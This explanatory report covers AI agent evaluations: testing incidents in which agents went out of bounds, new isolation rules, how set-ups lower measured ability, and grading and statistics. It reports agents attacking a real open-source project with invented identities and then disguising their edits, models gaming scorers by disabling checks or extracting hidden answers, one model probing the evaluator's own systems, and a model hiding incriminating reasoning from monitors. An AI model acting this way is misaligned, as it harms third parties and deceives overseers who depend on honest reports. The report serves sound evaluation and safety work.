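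OpenAI had a very similar case with Irregular. Axios reports that OpenAI's models mistakenly received internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test. Organisers can prevent such coincidences by using address endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that they never lead to a public site. However, these addresses look less realistic.

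### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK institute deliberately gave its agents internet access while comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two networks. It later found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that several of the attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by people's vigilance rather than by any technical barrier.

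On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the attack had begun up to three days earlier. AISI could have caught the behaviour sooner with monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but it had none.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would go out of bounds elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

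No agent tried to escape the sandbox, because agents could already reach the internet from it. The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, they identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the information they needed, so faulty instructions don't fully explain their behavior.

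### Organiser, developer and model

The outside organisers made mistakes that ordinary checks could have caught. Irregular supplied environments with an open connection and a target named after a real company. The UK institute allowed internet access in its cyber tests when the risk seemed acceptable with weaker models, and was slow to reconsider as models improved.

The developers made similar mistakes. Anthropic gave its models false information that it had not verified, and neither it nor Irregular watched the logs closely enough. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the package store and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the store.

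It is harder to judge how much the models are to blame. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given a false description of their situation and were mostly doing what it had asked. This is convincing for most of the research model's run, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. In the British case, no prompt had asked the agent to deceive anyone, although the institute can't say when, if ever, the agent understood that the people were real.

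Anthropic also says that its newest model was the only one to stop. This would fit a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more testing to be confident. The Decoder reports that METR, to get better evidence, has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to how the company trained and deployed the model.

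### Repeating the attack in a simulation

In September the UK's AISI published a safer experiment, in which everything the agent could reach was simulated. It tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the intended target relies on. AISI found that Astra did so without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

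A simulated attack harms nobody, so the evaluator can let it run to the end, repeat it and compare models under the same conditions. On the live internet, the institute had to stop everything as soon as it noticed a problem.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The company added tempting targets to the infrastructure surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave 48% and 0% for what appears to be a version of the same evaluation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the announcement for leaving out the independent findings, which OpenAI did include in its system card.

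Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests covered different kinds of misconduct. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident, after which it had also strengthened Astra's training. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct without learning to leave open-source maintainers alone. A company that tests only for the kind of misconduct in its last incident could easily miss other kinds.

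The simulated rates are not estimates of how often Astra would attack real projects. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 used the second reason to justify its actions on the real internet. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than either percentage, unless one model is much better than the other at recognising simulations.

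### New isolation rules and their cost in realism

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restarted its largest run on 28 August under new security requirements. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two separate network barriers. These workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a controlled cache of web pages.

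OpenAI has also changed its rule for stopping a test. On 27 June, the responders let the run continue when they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, monitors that examine the models' reasoning and actions should notify staff of a problem within 30 minutes. The company then expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

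Reading an agent's reasoning is a useful extra safeguard, but it cannot replace a closed network. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true of those agents, whose reasoning was often explicit. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade the company's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to try.

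OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records a temporary halt to training at Anthropic too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also promises stricter checks of outside suppliers.

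The UK institute had been tightening its rules for two months when it resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute set out to build network controls that allow only what a test needs, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also decided to check that each task can be solved within the rules, which removes one reason for an agent to go outside them.

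Irregular defended testing in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, arguing that the incidents show the need for rigorous evaluations in more carefully controlled environments. OpenAI kept Irregular as a tester for GPT-6 Astra, and the two companies agreed to write a white paper on containing models during tests.

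These restrictions make the tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, and an agent without it may fail only because it cannot download a tool or look up a manual. A well-stocked package store can supply the tools the organiser predicts, but the agent may decide halfway through that it needs a different one.

An organiser can limit the loss by starting with a closed network and reading the transcripts of failed runs. If agents repeatedly failed for lack of a particular tool, the organiser can add a copy of it and rerun those tasks. The change in the score shows roughly how much the closed network had lowered it. Only a task that still depends on a live service would justify an outside connection, limited to the addresses the task requires and monitored by someone who can cut it off.

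## Drawing out the model's full ability

A closed network is one of several reasons why a model may score below its real ability. This shortfall, which evaluators call the elicitation gap, is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with a better set-up. It matters most when a test finds nothing alarming, because a model that fails to break into a server, for example, may lack the ability, or the test set-up may have limited it. The table lists the usual causes, roughly in the order an organiser should check them.

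| Cause of a low score | What the transcripts show | What the organiser can change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The model declines, or a filter ends the run | Test a helpful-only version |
| Poor harness | The agent forgets what it has found and repeats its work | Keep the model's reasoning between steps, or try the developer's harness |
| Missing tools | The agent looks for a program that isn't there, or improvises one | Supply the tool and rerun the task |
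| Too small a budget | The agent is still making progress when the run ends | Allow more tokens or more attempts |
| No fine-tuning | Often nothing except failure | Train the model on similar tasks, if the developer permits it |

### Refusals

GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate refused a DNA-screening task, but SecureBio found that the railfree version of the same checkpoint succeeded in the large majority of attempts. If SecureBio had tested only the launch candidate, it could not have known whether the model was incapable of the task or capable but refusing.

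Models usually refuse only some of the questions, and the organiser has to decide how to count those refusals. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 65 correctly. It scores 45% if refusals count as wrong answers and 69% if the organiser leaves them out. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 80%, depending on how it did on the 35 it refused. The uncertainty grows with the refusal rate. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but that is weak evidence of how it would have done on the whole test. SecureBio's charts show results in a fainter colour when a model refused more than a quarter of the questions.

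A refusal can also contain the answer. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 refused in every run but still earned points because it then suggested a "safer" alternative that met many of the original criteria. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude such runs even when what followed the refusal was correct, so they can understate what a user would get.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused the highest-level planning steps of the same set of protein-design tasks, but did better than any other model on the tasks it attempted. It also rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering on average 82% of the original tools' performance. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards on, and it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The launch candidate's firm refusal of the screening task therefore did not reliably predict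 how it would treat other dangerous requests.

The launch candidate also took SecureBio's knowledge tests. Without Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, it scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on a test of standard molecular biology methods, and 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions on things only a handful of specialists know. It also scored 68% on World-Class Bio with Codex, which is unsurprising because software for managing long tasks does little to help a model that only has to answer a question.

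Even on a knowledge test, though, the set-up may affect the score. SecureBio puts the 68% about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5's score, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. In April it had measured 53.2% on a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5. A later checkpoint, a different harness or a different treatment of refusals could each explain the gap of about six points, which is a large part of the improvement from one model to the next.

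### ARC Prize's two harnesses

For an agent, the harness can matter more than anything else in the set-up. The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, which has nothing to do with safety. Its tasks are unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day the model was launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

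| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level. Its best run cost $18,817, against $26,098 for the best run in the Standard harness.

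The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows long, the adapter replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction).

OpenAI had already complained about the first arrangement. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it lost its oldest moves too. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. A developer's measurement of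 its own model deserves some suspicion, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with OpenAI's result.

An organiser comparing Astra with other companies' models should use its 62.7% score from the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that harness, so Astra's improvement is very large even when the harness is the same. OpenAI's launch table instead compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with the older model's 7.8%, and mentioned the change of harness only in a footnote. TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

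An organiser who wants to know what a determined person could get out of Astra should use the 99.9% score, because any paying developer can switch on the two settings, which are documented features. A safety evaluator who tested only in a minimal harness could miss more than a third of what the model can do. Greater reasoning effort would not have closed the gap, since Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

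A drawback of the Provider Adapter for safety work is that if the organiser can't read the reasoning passed between steps, it loses evidence of why an agent failed or whether it held back. Access to the raw chain of thought, which METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely solves this.

### Tools

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In one maze game, Astra started with a program for finding its way, added one for fighting guards and another for predicting patrols, and then wrote a script to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize cautions that results from this harness reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such help. That is a reason to report the results separately in a puzzle benchmark, but in a test of dangerous abilities it is mostly a reason to supply the tools, since a criminal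 would have them.

In its agent tests, SecureBio gives the model a command line, programs for comparing DNA sequences, and a simulator of a laboratory robot. Small obstacles can still lower the model's score. GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning but sometimes submitted a Python script with faulty indentation. A human user would fix such a mistake in seconds, so an organiser should usually let the agent see the error message and try again.

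### "The Last Ones" and the token budget

The UK institute built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can complete a long attack. It simulates a corporate network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is far more than most models' context windows can hold, so the harness relies on compaction.

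AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was second, averaging 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 later finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Because each model had only ten attempts, their ranking is less certain than the fact that some can finish.

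These results depended on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped at 10 million, it would have recorded that every model failed.

The institute found that, across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled human needs, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take roughly 16 to 40 million (2 million × 20^0.7 to 2 million × 20). The threshold for "The Last Ones" falls inside that range. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to matter most for judging danger.

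A token cap also distorts estimates of a model's time horizon. For the best recent models on the institute's shorter cyber tasks, the horizon at 80% reliability rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The increase is convincing, but the 14-hour estimate is imprecise because the longest task in the suite takes a human only 12 hours. AISI still publishes horizons at 2.5 million tokens and says that they understate what the models can do. The low cap lets it compare new models with old ones, much as the Standard harness does for ARC Prize.

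Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from a typical published level to a much higher one added about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, and about as little on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

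The benefit of more attempts depends partly on whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Someone planning a virus experiment may wait weeks for a result, so extra attempts at a biology question probably help them much less.

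McFadyen and colleagues also score a model on the best answer it gave during a run, even if the model later replaced that answer with a worse one. This suits a test of what the model can achieve, but it overstates how well the model would serve a user who couldn't tell which answer was best.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which none of these measures does. Using a helpful-only version removes the refusals but does not teach the model to use an unfamiliar tool or stay organised over a long task. Fine-tuning on a few hundred worked examples might.

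How much fine-tuning matters in a test depends on the attacker the organiser has in mind. An attacker who has stolen a model's weights, or downloaded open ones, can fine-tune the model, but one who can only query a closed model through an endpoint cannot unless the developer sells that service. A test without fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable guide to misuse of a hosted product, but a weaker guide to the danger if the weights are stolen.

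### When to stop

An organiser could go on improving its set-up indefinitely, so it needs some rule for stopping. The UK institute is working towards "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a larger budget still brings new tasks within the model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues measure something similar, the rate at which the score is still growing at the cap:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

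If a model scores 58% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, it is gaining about 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in tokens (2 / log10(2)). The curve counts as flat when this rate falls below 1 point. On the institute's 71 shorter cyber tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had levelled off at that budget, completing many of the 32 steps but not all. The earlier checkpoint was still improving at the same budget.

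This works well as a description, but it would be a fragile rule for ending a test because a single run could change the result. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks make 355 runs. If one additional run succeeds between half the cap and the cap, the growth is 0.94 points and the curve counts as flat, but if two succeed, the growth is 1.9 points and the model counts as still improving.

A flat curve also applies only to the harness that produced it. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from extra-high to maximum added 3.4 points, while changing the harness at maximum effort added 36. An organiser who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could score little higher.

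Irregular proposes a different criterion, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at a hard task at each of three token budgets, and every attempt uses its whole budget. At 10 million tokens, each attempt costs $2 and none succeeds. At 50 million, each costs $10 and four succeed, so the cost per success is $50. At 200 million, each costs $40 and five succeed, so the cost per success is $160. An organiser following Irregular's criterion would stop at 50 million tokens, where successes are cheapest. That is sensible if the question is what ordinary criminals would find worth paying for. But a hostile government might be willing to pay $160, so the criterion is a poor guide to the most that a model can do.

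Time is usually a bigger obstacle than money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, so 355 runs would cost about $3,550. But if every run used its full budget, they would need 17.75 billion tokens, which would take more than twelve days to process through an endpoint that accepts a million tokens a minute.

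The organiser can save most of that time by starting with a low token limit. A first pass at 2.5 million tokens per run takes at most 15 hours. If 15 tasks remain unsolved, five runs of each at 50 million tokens take up to 63 hours more, so the whole test fits into a five-day window with some room for mistakes. The organiser should then read the failed runs. If an agent was still finding new weaknesses when its tokens ran out, it needs a higher limit. More tokens probably won't help an agent that repeated the same failed command for its last 30 million, though a better harness might have helped it earlier.

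### Taking the developer's advice

The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, and it has a stake in the test results. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and gave SecureBio suggestions for drawing out the model's full ability. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods. Its general rule is to disclose which harnesses, tools and settings it used.

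A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a low score in a test of dangerous abilities, so advice from the developer that raises the score is hardly suspicious. The organiser should worry more about advice that the developer leaves out, or about a recommended harness that adds an undisclosed safety instruction. On commercial benchmarks, developers benefit from high scores, and critics have good reason to worry about them choosing the harness. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves.

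Taking the developer's advice therefore does little harm to independence as long as the organiser can check it. The organiser can run the same tasks in its own harness and the developer's, publish both results, as ARC Prize now intends to do for its benchmark, and report what the developer suggested. If the model scores lower on dangerous tasks in the developer's harness, the organiser should find out why before relying on that harness.

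### What an attacker could add later

Evaluators have days or weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as a model is available. Some of the attackers' gains will come from better software around the model. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, with no change to the model. People without special access can evidently get much more from a model than its first testers did, at least on puzzle games. Falling prices also help attackers, because a run that only a government would pay for this year may be cheap in two years.

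The developer can also raise the measured limit with a newer checkpoint. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

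In other respects these simulations are easier than real attacks. Nobody defends either network, and an agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms that would get a real intruder thrown out. The institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access, and it is building defended networks for later tests. An organiser that allows for a stronger attacker should also allow for a defender, and can't do this just by adding a margin to the score, because an agent with a better harness might finish all 32 steps more often but still fail against a company that notices the third step.

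## Scoring the runs and stating the uncertainty

After the last run, the organiser has to decide which attempts succeeded and how much to conclude from the success rate. A mistake in either step can be impossible to detect from the final percentage.

### Automatic scorers, model graders and people

An automatic scorer applies a fixed rule, such as checking whether a submitted flag matches the correct one or running unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as intended). It costs almost nothing to run, but a badly written rule produces the same error every time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. A scoring bug in METR's software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of answers, which led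 to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Some answers, such as laboratory protocols, have no single correct form, so a grader has to read them. The grader is often another language model, using a rubric in which specialists have set out what an answer must contain to earn each score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends checking such graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

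A grader's mistakes distort a score most when success is rare, as it often is in tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model gives a correct protocol in 2% of its answers, and the grader accepts 95% of the correct answers but also 10% of the wrong ones. The score will be 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.7%, nearly six times the true rate.

Specialists can correct the score by grading a random sample themselves. Suppose the grader passes 117 of 1,000 answers, or 11.7%. If it passed 23 of the 200 answers in the sample and the specialists pass only 4, the organiser subtracts the difference of 9.5 points and gets 2.2%. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that the network also recommends, refines this correction. But the 2.2% estimate still has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true rate could be close to zero or as high as 6%. In this case it would be better for the specialists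 to read all 117 answers that the grader passed.

Some work can't be scored well without human graders. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports new results on tasks relevant to AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. The researchers found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

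The International Network warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to measure whatever is easy to score automatically. This probably makes the models look more capable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. That is a serious flaw when judging whether AI could do a software engineer's job, but it matters less in a test of hacking, because an attacker doesn't need tidy code.

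### Reading the transcripts

A pass or a fail doesn't show how the agent reached that result. An agent may have failed because a tool was missing, or passed because it found the answer in a file that the organiser forgot to delete. When Kirgis and colleagues read the transcripts of a test of airline customer-service agents, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered measured reliability (the share of tasks an agent solves in all five attempts) by nearly 50%.

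Nobody can read every transcript of a large test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest choosing them partly at random and partly by warning signs:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts;
- runs that ended close to a token or step limit;
- tasks on which the same model sometimes passes and sometimes fails;
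- models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, evaluators should start with the successes on the hardest tasks, because there are usually few of them and each can change the conclusion.

Software can search the remaining transcripts, but simple searches miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues examined low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and noticed that agents had declined steps as "too dangerous". They searched for "dangerous", "sorry" and "not able", but some transcripts contained clear refusals that used none of these terms.

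The US centre uses language models as reviewers instead. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover missed cases. Several models review each transcript independently, and staff clarify the instructions where the models disagree. The reviewers became much more reliable once the centre gave them the intended solution, since an unusual way to solve a hacking challenge may be the right one.

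### Two kinds of cheating

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US centre used this tool to search old transcripts for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the organiser has built it. One form is solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and another is grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

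| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a successful cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code, with the fault already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (the centre's own version) | Crashed the server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit | 4.8% |

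People confirmed every case in the table, but the reviewers may have missed others, so the shares are lower bounds. The models also came from different periods and made different numbers of attempts, so the table is better evidence of which tests were vulnerable than of which models cheat.

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw by sending a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. According to CAISI, the model instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer recorded a success because it checked only whether the server still responded.

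The centre was partly at fault, because it had not told the agent that it must use the flaw. It now states this requirement and warns that any other method counts as a failure. It has also taken its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to installing packages and visiting approved addresses. Such loopholes can easily distort a comparison on a small test. CVE-Bench had 15 tasks in this analysis, so a model that passes one of them through a loophole gains almost 7 percentage points.

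Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. Every model the centre examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts at cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models it analysed did this in some of their runs. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more.

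In one case, UK AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the model afterwards is a poor way to find cheating, because models did not reliably report it and described it as wrong less than half the time. The chain of thought often didn't mention it. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines when to write out its reasoning, rarely wrote any for the action in question. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the agent did. The institute reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. It knows of no successful cheat in those results, though it can't rule out that its reviewers missed one.

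### How METR calculates a time horizon

Cheating affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol so badly that METR could not settle on a time horizon for the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to express AI ability in human terms.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts every task several times, six in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

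chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task of 2.5 hours and a 20% chance on one of 40 hours. With β at 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 10 hours, but the 80% horizon drops to about 38 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person.

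METR computes its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. Because similar tasks tend to have similar results, it redraws whole families of tasks first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

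### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and action. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

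| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Getting round the task is as good as solving it |

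The first treatment is METR's standard one. Its estimate may well be too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the upper end of the curve. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The third figure lies far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

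METR says none of the three results is robust, because they depend heavily on which cheats it detected and how it treated them. It adds that the prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

None of the confidence intervals includes this uncertainty, because bootstrapping shows only how much the result depends on the particular tasks and attempts, assuming every run is labelled correctly. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have noticed nothing unusual. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5 to 66 hours.

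METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

An organiser that decides how to treat cheating before seeing any results is less likely to choose, even unintentionally, the treatment that gives the answer it expected. The next best option is to publish all the results, as METR did. The real remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks, but few evaluators have time for this at the end of a testing window, which is a good reason to look for cheating in the pilot.

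### Uncertainty from the choice of curve and tasks

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its time horizon depends on modelling choices that look harmless. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines several of them, mostly with Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. If METR changes the data so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon falls to 9 hours, even though the altered results are strictly better. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks.

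About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, although the drop looks like a sign that the model had seen the answers. The drop comes almost entirely from five public tasks on AI research, most of which involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that kind of work in general. METR had also made a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

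The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It has therefore probably overestimated the length of some of the longest tasks in the set. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Most reasonable alternative modelling decisions give results within the published intervals, which are very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of them. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

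### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. For a pass rate p from N independent attempts, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 50 passes in 100 attempts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 40% to 60%.

This formula is too optimistic if the 100 attempts are ten at each of ten tasks. Repeating a task shows how reliably the model does that task, but says little about other tasks of the same kind. For n tasks with K attempts at each, the variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts:

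variance = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × K)

The between-task variance measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one task to another. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the model's success rate on each task. Running more attempts per task reduces only the within-task variance's contribution to the uncertainty in the overall score.

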